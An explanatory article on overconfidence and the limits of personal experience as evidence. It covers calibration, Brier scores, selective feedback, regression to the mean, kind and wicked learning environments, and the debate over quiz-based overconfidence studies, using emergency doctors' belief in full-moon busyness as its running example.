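# Overconfidence and the limits of personal experience as evidence

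## What overconfidence means and how it is measured

Overconfidence is having more confidence in a belief, or in oneself, than the facts justify. Psychologists study it by asking people how sure they are and then checking how often they are right. Moore and Healy (2008) note in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* that researchers have used it to explain wars, strikes, lawsuits, failed businesses and stock market bubbles. It is also relevant when people defend a belief by saying they have seen it for themselves.

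Many people who work in hospitals believe that a full moon brings in more patients. In *‘Full moon madness’ in the ER*, Selby (2015) interviewed John Becher, who had practised emergency medicine for nearly 40 years. Becher once ran emergency services at a medical centre in Atlantic City, next to an 11-bed psychiatric emergency unit. "Anytime the moon was full," he recalled, "that area was overflowing." Selby also cites a 2011 study in which more than 40% of medical staff believed that the moon's phases can affect behaviour. Some hospitals add staff on full-moon nights, according to *Many medical professionals believe full moons bring chaos to their hospitals* in Becker's Hospital Review.

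Patient counts do not support the belief. JournalFeed's *Lunacy* summarises a study of 8,415,412 emergency call-outs in the United States, which compared the three days around a full moon with three-day periods a week before and a week after. If the moon had no influence, about a third of the calls would fall in the full-moon period, and 33% did. Psychiatric emergencies showed no significant difference either. *No influence of moon phases on emergency trauma admission* (Migliorini, Maffulli and colleagues, 2025) matched 53,594 trauma patients at a university hospital in Aachen, Germany, against the share of the moon lit each day and found a correlation of −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The study covered only one hospital and did not adjust for weekends or holidays, but its result agrees with the American one.

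*The dark side of the moon*, a study in the Medical Journal of Australia, offers some evidence for a narrower claim, that violent and acute behavioural disturbance is more common at full moon. The false belief is that full moons make emergency services busier. These studies didn't count the patients in Becher's 11 beds, but a unit that overflowed at every full moon would be a strange exception to the pattern in eight million calls.

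Whether a belief is false, whether the person held it too confidently and whether the evidence for it was poor are separate questions, so it is too early to conclude that Becher was overconfident. Paul Allegretti, who directs an emergency medicine training programme in Illinois, told Selby that people seem sicker when the moon is full, but added, "I don't think I could ever prove it". He shares much the same belief as Becher but holds it less firmly. Having good evidence is also different from being right. Someone who picks the right answer by tossing a coin has no grounds for it, and a careful forecaster with excellent data may give rain a 70% chance on a day that stays dry.

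Becher relied on many memories but had no count of quiet full moons or of crowded nights in other phases. Eric Moon, who had worked nights in emergency medicine for 12 years, told Selby that hectic nights come in every phase. Becher needed a base rate, which is how often something happens across a whole class of similar cases. Here, that is how often the unit was full on any night, whatever the moon's phase. If the unit was full one night in three, it would be full on about four full moons a year by chance. Over a 40-year career, that would be more than 150 such nights to remember.

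Two habits of mind make such memories even less reliable. Availability is judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Bryan Bledsoe, who reviewed 30 years of lunar studies and found no correlations, gives a similar explanation in The DO's *Is the ER really any wilder during a full moon?* (2021). A full moon is striking, he says, so people remember it together with the calls that came in under it, and most never notice the other phases. Confirmation bias is seeking, reading or weighing evidence in ways that favour a belief already held. Moon recalled that at every full moon somebody on the staff predicts a rough night. A colleague who agrees may then take an ordinary rush as proof and think nothing of a quiet shift.

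### Three forms of overconfidence

Moore and Healy reviewed the research literature and found that psychologists used "overconfidence" for three different errors. They illustrated these with the example of a student taking a ten-question quiz.

Overestimation is believing that one's performance or ability is better than it is. A student who thinks she got five answers right when she got three has overestimated her score by two. About 64% of the empirical studies in Moore and Healy's search examined overestimation.

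Overplacement is believing that one ranks higher among other people than one does. If the student thinks she came top but half the class did better, she has overplaced herself. Moore and Healy measure it by subtracting a person's actual lead over someone else from the lead she believes she has. By this measure, a student who expects to beat a classmate by three points and does so has made no error.

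Overprecision is being too sure that one's belief or estimate is accurate. Suppose 100 students each say they are at least 90% sure they scored below five. At most about ten should be wrong, so if 20 scored five or higher, the group was overprecise. Researchers often ask for ranges instead. For example, they might ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile. If people's ranges contain the true value much less than 90% of the time, they are making them too narrow. Becher's claim was about the world, not a test score or his rank among physicians, so if he was overconfident, he was overprecise.

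A person can make one of these errors without the others, and can even err in opposite directions at once. Take a student who gets nine out of ten on an easy quiz. She guesses that she got eight and that her classmates averaged six, when they also averaged nine. She has underestimated her own score by one point, and she has overplaced herself by two, since she believes in a two-point lead that does not exist. On a hard quiz she gets one right, thinks she got three, and supposes that her classmates averaged five when they also averaged one. Now she overestimates her score by two points and places herself two points too low. (Moore and Healy found both patterns in an experiment of their own.)

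Overprecision can also occur alone. Suppose that before each of ten quizzes the student predicts a score of six for herself and for the class. Each time, she says she is 90% sure that her own score will be between five and seven. Her scores are 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 8 and 9. They average six, and so does the class, so she has neither overestimated nor overplaced herself. But only four of the ten scores fall inside her range.

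In the most common experiments on overconfidence, researchers cannot separate overestimating one's performance from being too certain of a belief. They ask a question, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then ask how likely it is that the answer given is right. Moore and Healy point out that the two errors are the same here, because someone who is too sure of her answer is also overestimating her performance on that item. To separate them, researchers have to ask a different question, such as how many answers out of ten the person thinks she got right.

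### Why it takes a series of judgments

Becher's mistake about the moon cannot by itself show that he was overconfident. Someone who gives a proposition a 70% chance of being true is also giving it a 30% chance of being false, so one error does not invalidate the judgment. *Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982) contrasts this with a person who gives a 70% chance to each of 10,000 independent propositions, only 25 of which prove true. In that case, something is wrong. A single error does refute a claim of literal certainty, but people who say they are sure rarely mean that there is no chance they are wrong.

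The 10,000 judgments lack calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of judgments made with that confidence that prove right. An earlier report by the same authors, also titled *Calibration of Probabilities* (1976), gives an example. When a well-calibrated person assigns a probability of 0.8 to each of many statements, 80% of them turn out true in the long run. If 70% do, the person is overconfident, and if 95% do, the person is underconfident. The hit rate is the share of judgments that turn out right or, for ranges, the share that contain the true value.

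How long the series must be depends on the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose someone answers ten questions, claims 90% confidence in each and gets seven right. A person whose answers each had a 90% chance of being right would do that badly, or worse, about 7% of the time. Bad luck can't plausibly explain 75 right out of 100, because such a person would expect 90 right, give or take about three, if the questions are independent of one another. Researchers often reach large numbers by pooling answers from many people, but Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that this can hide differences between individuals, because calibration is essentially a property of one person.

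### Reading a calibration curve

A calibration curve shows how closely confidence matches accuracy at each level of confidence. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a method in which the researcher collects many judgments whose answers are known or soon will be, then groups them by stated confidence, such as 60% to 69%. For each group, the researcher plots the share that proved true against the group's average confidence. NOAA's *Probability Verification*, a page from the US weather and ocean agency, uses groups ten percentage points wide. Perfect calibration is the diagonal line, where things given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.

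With two-option questions, where confidence in the chosen answer starts at 50%, an overconfident person's curve runs below the diagonal. On a scale from 0 to 100%, an overconfident forecaster's probabilities are too extreme at both ends, so the curve lies below the diagonal on the right and above it on the left, where events she called nearly impossible happen fairly often.

Real curves can have other shapes. In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau published a check on 85 forecasts of rain:

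| Forecast probability of rain | Share of cases in which it rained |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 0.20 to 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 to 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.60 to 0.79 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.50 |

The forecasts overstated the chance of rain across most of the scale. When the forecast was 80% or more, it rained only half the time, which looks like overconfidence in the bottom row alone. Forecasts between 20% and 39% were also too high, but there the error was too little confidence that the day would be dry.

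### Discrimination and the Brier score

A well-calibrated forecast is not necessarily useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. She lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that turn out true than to things that do not. A colleague who says 60% before every wet day and 40% before every dry one has perfect discrimination but poor calibration. Anyone who notices the pattern can correct for it by reading 60% as certain rain and 40% as certain dry weather. Zhu and Ebert, who work on checking weather forecasts and call the two qualities reliability and resolution, treat them as independent for this reason. In principle, statistical correction can always fix calibration, but it cannot add discrimination.

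The measure that researchers most often use to combine the two comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its simpler form, the Brier score is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of judgments, f is the stated probability and o is the outcome. Lower scores are better. A person who is certain and right every time scores 0, and the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* shows that a person who says 50% every time scores exactly 0.25.

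A person who answers 100 questions at 90% confidence and gets 75 right is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Each right answer adds a penalty of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 75 × 0.01 + 25 × 0.81 = 21, so her Brier score, the average over 100 answers, is 0.21. If she had given the same answers but said 75% each time, she would have scored 0.1875. The difference, 0.0225, is the square of her overconfidence (0.15²). In general, someone who gets 75% of her answers right and states the same confidence p for all of them will score 0.1875 + (p − 0.75)², which is lowest when p equals her true hit rate. Brier wanted a score with this property, and remarked that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he tries to beat it with unjustified certainty.

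Because the gap is squared, the score does not show whether someone is overconfident or underconfident. If the same person had said 60% each time, she would have been underconfident but would still have scored 0.21.

Discrimination shows up when confidence varies. Suppose another person also gets 75 out of 100 answers right, but says 100% for 50 of them, all correct, and 50% for the other 50, of which 25 are correct. Her score is 0.125, compared with 0.1875 for someone who says 75% throughout. Both have the same number of right answers and are equally well calibrated, so the whole improvement comes from her ability to tell the answers she knows from her guesses.

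Interpreting a Brier score requires knowing which scale it is on, because some studies use Brier's original formula, which gives scores twice as large. That formula adds the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain". The two errors are always equal on a yes-or-no question, so the scale runs from 0 to 2. On this scale, the overconfident quiz-taker scores 0.42 and her calibrated version scores 0.375.

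A Brier score means little without a comparison, and the base rate provides one. Brier gives an example of ten actual forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who couldn't tell the occasions apart could do no better than to forecast a 30% chance of rain every time, which scores 0.42 on the original scale. The actual forecasts did better, scoring 0.19.

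## Why one person's experience is a limited sample

Even if Becher had remembered every shift of his career perfectly and made no mistakes in reasoning about them, his experience could still have misled him. One person's experience is usually a small sample of what happens in the world, and the person's own choices often determine which cases it includes. A perfect reasoner who knew how her sample had come about could allow for its gaps by being less sure, but she couldn't work out what the missing cases would have shown. Most people don't know which cases they are missing.

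### Small samples

A doctor gives a new drug to 30 patients and none of them is harmed. If the drug harmed one patient in ten, the chance of this result would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so the doctor has some reason to think the true rate is lower. But the chance would be 21% if the drug harmed one patient in 20, and 55% if it harmed one in 50. At a rate of one in 50, then, most doctors who tried the drug on 30 patients would see no harm.

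If something has not happened in n cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit is the rate p at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no events in n cases, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. For a doctor who has seen no harm in 30 patients, the rule gives a limit of 10%, and the exact answer is 9.5%. To bring the limit down to one in 1,000, the doctor would need 3,000 patients without a case of harm.

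According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require the rule to be applied to side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a record of zero events means little without knowing how thoroughly and for how long anyone looked for harm. If some of the 30 patients saw another doctor about their side effects, the clean record is weaker evidence than it seems.

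The cases also have to be separate draws from the group in question. Someone who has eaten peanuts 30 times without a reaction has good evidence about her own next peanut, but she is a sample of one for estimating how many people are allergic. By the 5% standard, one unharmed person rules out only allergy rates above 95%.

### Selective feedback

A large sample can mislead too, if the person learning from it sees only some of the outcomes. *Confidence in Judgment* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1978) examines how people stay confident in judgments that have little or no accuracy. Part of the answer it gives is that people act on their judgments, and those actions determine which outcomes they see. For example, an employer never sees how the applicants she rejected would have done.

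Suppose that 100 people apply for 20 jobs and that 80 of them could do the work well. The manager chooses by the firmness of their handshakes, which has nothing to do with the job. On average, the result will be this:

| | Would do the job well | Would do it badly |
|---|---|---|
| Hired | 16 | 4 |
| Rejected | 64 | 16 |

The manager sees 16 good hires out of 20, a success rate of 80%. Hiring at random would have given her the same rate, but she could only discover this from the bottom row, which covers the applicants she rejected, and they now work somewhere else. *Why don't they learn*, a commentary on hiring, suggests that managers probably assume their rejections were right. If this manager does, she will credit herself with 96 correct decisions out of 100. She actually made 32, the 16 good hires and the 16 rejections of people who would have done badly.

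In this example, all of her success comes from the high base rate of capable applicants, but her own actions can produce the same result. If only half of the applicants were capable, she would hire ten good workers and ten poor ones. If the company's training then turned six of the poor ones into good ones, she would again count 16 successes out of 20. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981) summarises a formal model from their earlier paper, which combined the accuracy of a person's judgment with features of the task such as the share of applicants hired. They found a wide range of conditions under which people would learn to be overconfident in poor judgment and remain so. The model shows that this can happen, but doesn't measure how many real managers it happens to. A company could check its own managers' judgment by hiring a few applicants at random and comparing their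 work with that of the applicants the managers chose.

Sometimes people's experience is skewed because they don't see certain outcomes. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) point out in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* that failed entrepreneurs drop out of sight. A person who judges a new business's chance of success by the founders she meets will therefore overestimate it. Investment companies close their worst funds, which makes the past returns of the remaining ones look better than investors' actual results. Managers notice when an employee fails at a task, but when an employee succeeds, they seldom learn how much more the employee could have done.

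### Missing comparisons

Even someone who sees every outcome of what she did may not know what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that a mother gives her family a herbal remedy for 60 colds, and 45 of them clear up within a week. To find out whether the remedy helped, she needs a table with four cells:

| | Better within a week | Not better within a week |
|---|---|---|
| Took the remedy | 45 | 15 |
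| Took nothing | 30 | 10 |

With these numbers, 75% of the colds cleared up in a week with or without the remedy, so there is no sign that it had any effect. The remedy would look useful if only 20 of the 40 untreated colds had cleared up, and harmful if 36 had. In all three cases, she would see the same 45 successes and sincerely report that the remedy usually works.

People seem to remember counts of successes more easily than rates. Einhorn and Hogarth describe experiments in which the psychologist William Estes showed people the results of simulated opinion polls and found that they stored the outcomes as frequencies rather than probabilities. To turn a frequency into a probability, a person must also consider the times the event did not occur.

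### Regression to the mean

A complete table can still be misleading if people choose when to take the remedy, because they tend to take it when they feel worst. For example, a man's back pain might average 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and he might see an osteopath only in weeks when it reaches 8. Temporary causes, such as poor sleep or a long drive, partly explain an unusually bad week, and they will probably not all recur the following week. His pain is therefore likely to fall with or without treatment. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

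The size of the fall depends on the correlation between one week's pain and the next. If that correlation is 0.5 and the pain varies equally from week to week, the best prediction for the following week is

5 + 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 6.5

On average, he will improve by 1.5 points after a treatment that does nothing. Comparing treated weeks with all other weeks would not help him, because the other weeks were milder to begin with. He needs to know what happens after equally bad weeks when he stays at home. The surest way to find out is to toss a coin each time the pain reaches 8 to decide whether he goes for treatment.

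The same arithmetic applies to good weeks. A sales manager who praises staff after their best weeks and reprimands them after their worst will usually see sales fall after praise and rise after a reprimand, even if neither has any effect. A manager who concluded that harshness works would be relying on accurate memories.

People do not readily expect regression to the mean. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, give the example of Julie, a student about to graduate who could read fluently at age four. Most people asked to guess her final grade average choose one as exceptional as her early reading. Early reading is only weakly linked to final grades, so a sensible guess would be much closer to an ordinary student's average.

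### Early bad luck

The hiring manager's feedback made her too positive about her method. When people are free to stop trying something that disappoints them, they tend to become too negative about it instead. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. A diner who first visits a restaurant on a bad night doesn't go back, so her low opinion lasts. A diner whose first meal was better than usual returns, has some ordinary dinners, and corrects her opinion.

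Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that trying something less often after a poor start is enough to produce the effect, even if people don't give up entirely. In his example, an option has payoffs that vary around a true average of zero, with a standard deviation of one. Each person tries it twice, then ten more times if the average of those two trials is positive, or once more if it is negative. She then averages all the payoffs she has seen.

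Suppose the true average is zero and someone's first two trials average +1, for a total of 2. Her next ten trials should add about zero, so her final average will be around 2/12, or 0.17. Someone whose first two trials average −1 takes only one more, so her final average will be around −2/3, or −0.67. Good and bad starts of the same size are equally likely, but the bad start has four times the weight in the final average. Across all possible starts, the expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of people end up with an average below the true value, even though each calculates it correctly. The bias shrinks as people gather more trials, and it reverses if they examine disappointing things more closely than pleasing ones.

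Denrell considers careful learners, who trust an average of three trials less than an average of twelve. They update their beliefs using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, and their errors cancel out on average. Yet in the standard case, where both the payoffs and the options' true averages follow a bell curve, more than half of these learners still end up with an estimate below the average for options of that kind. A smaller number overestimate, by larger amounts.

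The mechanism may explain some social judgments. Denrell's *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005) starts from the fact that people see more of those they like. Someone who forms a bad first impression of a colleague at the next desk will have many chances to correct it, but may never again meet a person from another neighbourhood or social group who made a bad impression. People could then think worse of outsiders even if they weighed everything they saw fairly. Denrell cites experiments that support the hot stove effect in individuals, but his account of attitudes towards outsiders is one possible explanation, and prejudice could produce the same pattern.

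Pooling many people's experience does not necessarily remove the bias. If shoppers avoid products with poor reviews, those products get few new reviews, so a product with unluckily bad early reviews can keep its low rating.

### Weighing experience against other evidence

A man has taken a new migraine pill five times, and each time the pain went within two hours. How confident he should be that it will work the next time depends on what he knew before he started, which statisticians call his prior.

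Suppose someone has seen a treatment work five times out of five. If he began by considering every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, he had a uniform prior, which has the same effect as starting with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. His five real successes bring the total to six out of seven, so his estimate should be about 86%. If he instead began with records of 1,000 similar patients, of whom 500 got relief, his five successes bring the total to 505 out of 1,005, or about 50.25%. He would need 2,500 successes in a row to reach 86%.

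Five successes out of five are weak evidence that the pill works reliably, because a pill that works half the time still has a one in 32 chance of succeeding five times in a row. If 1,000 people each take such a pill five times, about 31 will have a perfect record by luck, and they are the people most likely to recommend it to their friends.

A prior worth 1,000 cases is appropriate only if those cases resemble his own. If the patients had a different type of migraine, he might reasonably count their records as only ten cases, including five successes. His estimate would then be 10 out of 15, or 67%. People weighing their own experience against published data may agree about the arithmetic but disagree about how far the data apply to them.

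Group averages sometimes do apply badly to individuals. Suppose 1,000 patients each take a migraine pill once and it works for 50% of them. The pill could work half the time for everybody, or it could work 90% of the time for half of the patients and 10% of the time for the rest. The records would look the same in both cases, but researchers can tell them apart by giving the same patients the pill several times. If patients are divided as in the second case, five successes in a row are about 59,000 times more likely for a patient who responds well than for one who does not. A man who has had five successes in a row can then be almost certain that he responds well, and he should expect relief about 90% of the time. His own experience is much better evidence about his next migraine than the average is. It is still poor evidence about anyone else's, so if a friend asks how likely the pill is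 to work for her, the best answer remains 50%.

A single experience can refute a universal claim. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, and one patient who recovers from a disease refutes the claim that nobody does. One patient harmed by a drug disproves the claim that it never causes harm, which thirty unharmed patients could not prove. The observation must be correct, meaning that the patient really had the disease or the drug really caused the harm. Even then, a counterexample shows only that exceptions occur, not how common they are. A man whose grandfather smoked until he was 95 can refute the claim that smoking kills every smoker, but few people make that claim, and he has learned very little about the risk.

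### Kind and wicked environments

Experience also deserves more weight when it comes with good feedback. In 2001, the psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind environments, where feedback is representative of what a person must later judge, from wicked ones, where feedback is missing, delayed or misleading. His example of a wicked environment was a New York doctor in the early twentieth century who was known for predicting typhoid before other signs appeared by feeling patients' tongues. His predictions were always right because he was infecting the patients with his unwashed hands.

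Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer later made the distinction more exact. They compare the setting in which a person learns something with the setting in which she applies it, and ask whether the information in the two matches. Their example is a manager who uses a test to choose employees:

| Match between the two settings | What happens to the manager | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The test predicts performance perfectly | Kind |
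| Exact apart from random error | The test predicts performance imperfectly | Kind |
| Some relevant cases are missing from what she learned | She never sees the work of people who scored below 10, because she does not hire them | Wicked |
| What she learned includes cases that no longer arise | A local university has lowered its admission standards, and the strongest candidates have stopped applying without her noticing | Wicked |
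| The settings overlap only in part, for systematic reasons | The people she hires get excellent mentors, which inflates their performance | Wicked |
| None | She judges by physical appearance, which is unrelated to performance | Wicked |

Outcomes in a kind environment can still be hard to predict. If a test is only loosely related to performance, a manager who relies on it will make many errors, and a manager in some of the wicked environments could do better for a while. But random errors tend to even out as experience accumulates, while a systematic mismatch remains. A manager who hires another 1,000 people with scores above 10 will still know nothing about how people with scores below 10 would perform. Hogarth and colleagues argue that people generally assume their experience matches the new situation and apply what they have learned. They add that it is often unclear how even a good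 statistician should correct for missing observations.

They suggest building kind environments on purpose. In earlier experiments, Hogarth and Soyer let people watch a run of simulated outcomes for probability problems that most people get wrong, and their answers were then quite accurate. But good feedback is not always enough. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2020) gave people a simple problem of revising a belief, and most ignored the base rate at first. After 200 rounds of feedback, their beliefs were still further from the correct answer than those of a comparison group whose version of the problem did not allow that mistake. The people who had ignored the base rate paid only partial attention to the feedback. Chess players can also stay overconfident, even though they get a clear result after every game.

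### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career on experiments in which people's intuitive judgments went wrong. Gary Klein had studied experts whose intuitions were right, such as fire commanders who could sense that a building was about to collapse. They expected to disagree when they began working together, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. First, the environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relation to what happens next. Second, the person must have had enough opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

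Nurses in intensive care units for newborn babies can meet both conditions. In one study that Kahneman and Klein describe, nurses recognised life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not explain how. By questioning them about particular cases, researchers identified the cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A person who picks individual stocks fails the condition about cues, because the price already reflects any public information that would help. Practice cannot teach a pattern that doesn't exist, though luck will give some stock pickers an impressive record. Cues can be valid without being infallible. Poker meets the condition because good play improves a player's chances, even though she will lose many hands.

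Kahneman and Klein acknowledge a weakness in the evidence for expert intuition. Field researchers in Klein's tradition usually rely on colleagues' opinions to identify experts, and seldom have a numerical record of how often each expert was right. Colleagues' opinions can separate a strong fire commander from a weak one, but this is a lower standard than the one Kahneman's side prefers, which compares people with a statistical formula that makes the best use of the same information. In a review of 136 such comparisons, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, formulas did better in 63, human experts did better in eight, and the two did equally well in 65. Kahneman and Klein attribute the formulas' advantage to tasks with weak cues. A formula can detect a faint pattern and apply it consistently, which people rarely do.

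An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he could tell how each would perform. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt that he understood each new candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well information fits together, whatever its quality. Several weak reasons that repeat the same point can make a person very sure. Kahneman and Klein recommend looking instead at the environment and the person's history of learning in it.

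This has to be done separately for each task, since the same person can be an expert in one part of a job and not in another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. It also helps reconcile their view that medicine in general has fairly good cues with Hogarth's view that emergency doctors work in a wicked environment. In a passage quoted in *Is teaching a wicked game*, Hogarth contrasts these doctors with weather forecasters, who soon learn whether it rained. An emergency doctor can see within minutes whether a drug has eased a patient's breathing, but may never hear what happened to a patient who went home. Becher's 40 years could have made him excellent at treating the patients in front of him without teaching him how often his unit filled up when the moon was not full.

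## Quiz experiments on overconfidence and the dispute over what they measure

Much of the evidence for overconfidence comes from quizzes, because psychologists can get 50 judgments from a student in an afternoon and look up the answers. They cannot tell whether Becher is overconfident from his one belief about the moon. Since the early 1990s, researchers have argued about how much of the overconfidence found in quizzes comes from faulty judgment and how much comes from the choice of questions and how the results are counted.

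### The two standard tasks

In the two-choice task, a person answers a question such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants, then states how likely her answer is to be right, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. After many questions, the researcher can draw a calibration curve from her responses.

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, report a typical result. They gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz 50 general-knowledge questions, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. The students' average confidence was 66.7%, but they got only 52.9% right. Even their most confident answers were often wrong:

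| Stated confidence | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|
| 100% | 72.4% |
| 91 to 99% | 66.3% |
| 81 to 90% | 58.0% |

The researchers warned half the students that people tend to be overconfident, and offered half of them a prize of 20 marks or a bottle of champagne for the best performance. Neither the warning nor the prize reduced the gap.

In the range task, a person gives a low and a high figure for a quantity, such as the length of the Nile, so that she is 90% sure the true value lies between them. According to Moore and Healy, earlier studies found that these ranges contained the true value only 30% to 50% of the time.

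Ignorance alone does not explain such low hit rates. A person who knows almost nothing about the Nile can still be right by saying that it is between 100 and 20,000 kilometres long. She misses only if her range is narrower than her knowledge supports.

### The hard-easy effect

In 1977 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that overconfidence on two-choice quizzes depends on how hard the questions are. People were overconfident when they got fewer than about 75% of the answers right and underconfident when they got more right. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect.

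Difficulty has the opposite effect on how people compare themselves with others. Moore and Healy describe studies in which people rated themselves below the median at juggling and riding a unicycle. In another, students facing a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon gave themselves, on average, a 6% chance of beating a fellow student. Two students cannot both have a 6% chance of beating each other unless they nearly always tie. On easy or familiar tasks such as driving, most people think they are better than average.

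### Moore and Healy's explanation

Moore and Healy proposed that both patterns have the same cause. After a quiz, a person has only a rough idea of how well she did, and an even rougher idea of how well others did. When information is poor, a sensible estimate stays close to what she expected beforehand, so her estimate of her own score moves only part of the way from that expectation towards the truth, and her estimate of other people's scores moves less.

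In their model, a person's score is the average score on the quiz plus a personal amount for her skill or luck. Her feeling about how she did equals her true score plus some random error. Suppose that, before the quiz, the average score has a variance of 6 in her mind, the personal part has a variance of 2, and the error in her feeling has a variance of 2. The total is 10. Bayes' theorem then gives these estimates:

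Own score = 0.2 × (expected score) + 0.8 × (how it felt)

Others' scores = 0.4 × (expected score) + 0.6 × (how it felt)

The weight of 0.2 is the error's share of total variance. For other people's scores the weight rises to 0.4, because she can learn nothing about their skill or luck from her own.

Now suppose she expects to score 5 out of 10. On a hard quiz, she and everyone else score 1, and it feels like a 1. On an easy quiz, they all score 9, and it feels like a 9.

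| | True score, for everyone | Her estimate of her own score | Her estimate of others' scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard quiz | 1 | 1.8 | 2.6 | Overestimates her score by 0.8 and places herself 0.8 too low |
| Easy quiz | 9 | 8.2 | 7.4 | Underestimates her score by 0.8 and places herself 0.8 too high |

She made no error of reasoning in either case, since both estimates were the best she could make given what she knew. Moore and Healy claim only that people's estimates usually fall between what they expected and what the evidence suggests, not that people actually do this calculation.

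To test the theory, they had 82 students take 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each, a third of them easy, a third medium and a third hard. Before each quiz, participants spread 100% of probability over the 11 possible scores, once for themselves and once for a randomly chosen earlier participant. They did the same after the quiz, before seeing the answers, and were paid by a rule that rewarded honest probabilities. Beforehand, they expected an average of 5.36 both for themselves and for the other person. Afterwards, the averages were:

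| Quiz | Actual score | Estimate of own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

All four predicted errors appeared. Participants saw their results after every round, but their errors did not steadily shrink. Moore and Healy had expected this, because someone who is already making the best use of poor information has little to learn from feedback.

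The pattern does not hold everywhere. In *Overestimating the Self, Outranking the Group* (2025), 414 students in Istanbul guessed their instructor's favourite songs and then judged how well they and their classmates had done. They had few clues, so the theory suggests that they should have overestimated their scores but placed themselves too low relative to their classmates. They did overestimate their scores, but they also thought they had beaten their classmates. One possible reason is that Moore and Healy's participants started out expecting to do no better than anyone else, whereas many of the Istanbul students, who saw the instructor every week, seemed to think they were good at reading such a person. They could have kept that belief even after a hard task.

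### Questions chosen to surprise

Gigerenzer and colleagues argued that the usual quizzes make people look overconfident because of how researchers choose the questions. In their theory, a person who does not know which of two German cities is larger looks for a clue, such as whether one of them has a football team in the top league. Among West German cities of more than 100,000 people, a city with such a team was larger than a city without one in 91% of pairs. If she has learned roughly how reliable the clue is, she will choose the city with the team and feel about 91% sure, which makes her well calibrated over all such pairs.

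But people who write quizzes like surprising questions. One example from Gigerenzer and colleagues is whether New York or Rome is farther north. The answer is Rome, and almost everyone gets it wrong, perhaps because New York has colder winters. Climate is normally a good clue to latitude, so a person who relies on it is right to be fairly confident, but she would look overconfident on a quiz full of such exceptions.

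To test this idea, they drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and asked the same Konstanz students about all 300 possible pairs. The students' average confidence was 70.8%, and they got 71.7% of the answers right, so the overall overconfidence had disappeared. They were still too sure of the answers they called "certain", 9% of which were wrong. In a second experiment with 97 new students, overconfidence was two to four percentage points on random pairs of cities and 14 to 16 on general-knowledge questions.

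More recent data also show how much overconfidence depends on the questions. Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, gave 323 people two six-question tests. One used problems designed to suggest a wrong answer. For example, if you pass the runner in second place, you are now in second place, but many people say first. On average, people thought they had solved 4.4 of these problems but had solved 2.8. The other test measured ordinary numerical skill, and on average the same people correctly estimated that they had answered 3.3 questions right.

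Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected in 1992 that the random city questions were easier than the general-knowledge questions. The students got 72% of the city questions right, compared with 53% of the general-knowledge questions, so the hard-easy effect alone would predict less overconfidence on the easier set. Griffin and Tversky asked people to compare American states by population, voting rate and level of education. People were again overconfident, although nobody had picked the questions to mislead them.

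Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, collected the two-choice studies published up to 1998 and some unpublished ones to settle the matter. They found 95 groups of participants who had answered selected questions and 35 who had answered questions drawn at random from a defined set:

| | Selected questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
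| Share right | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |

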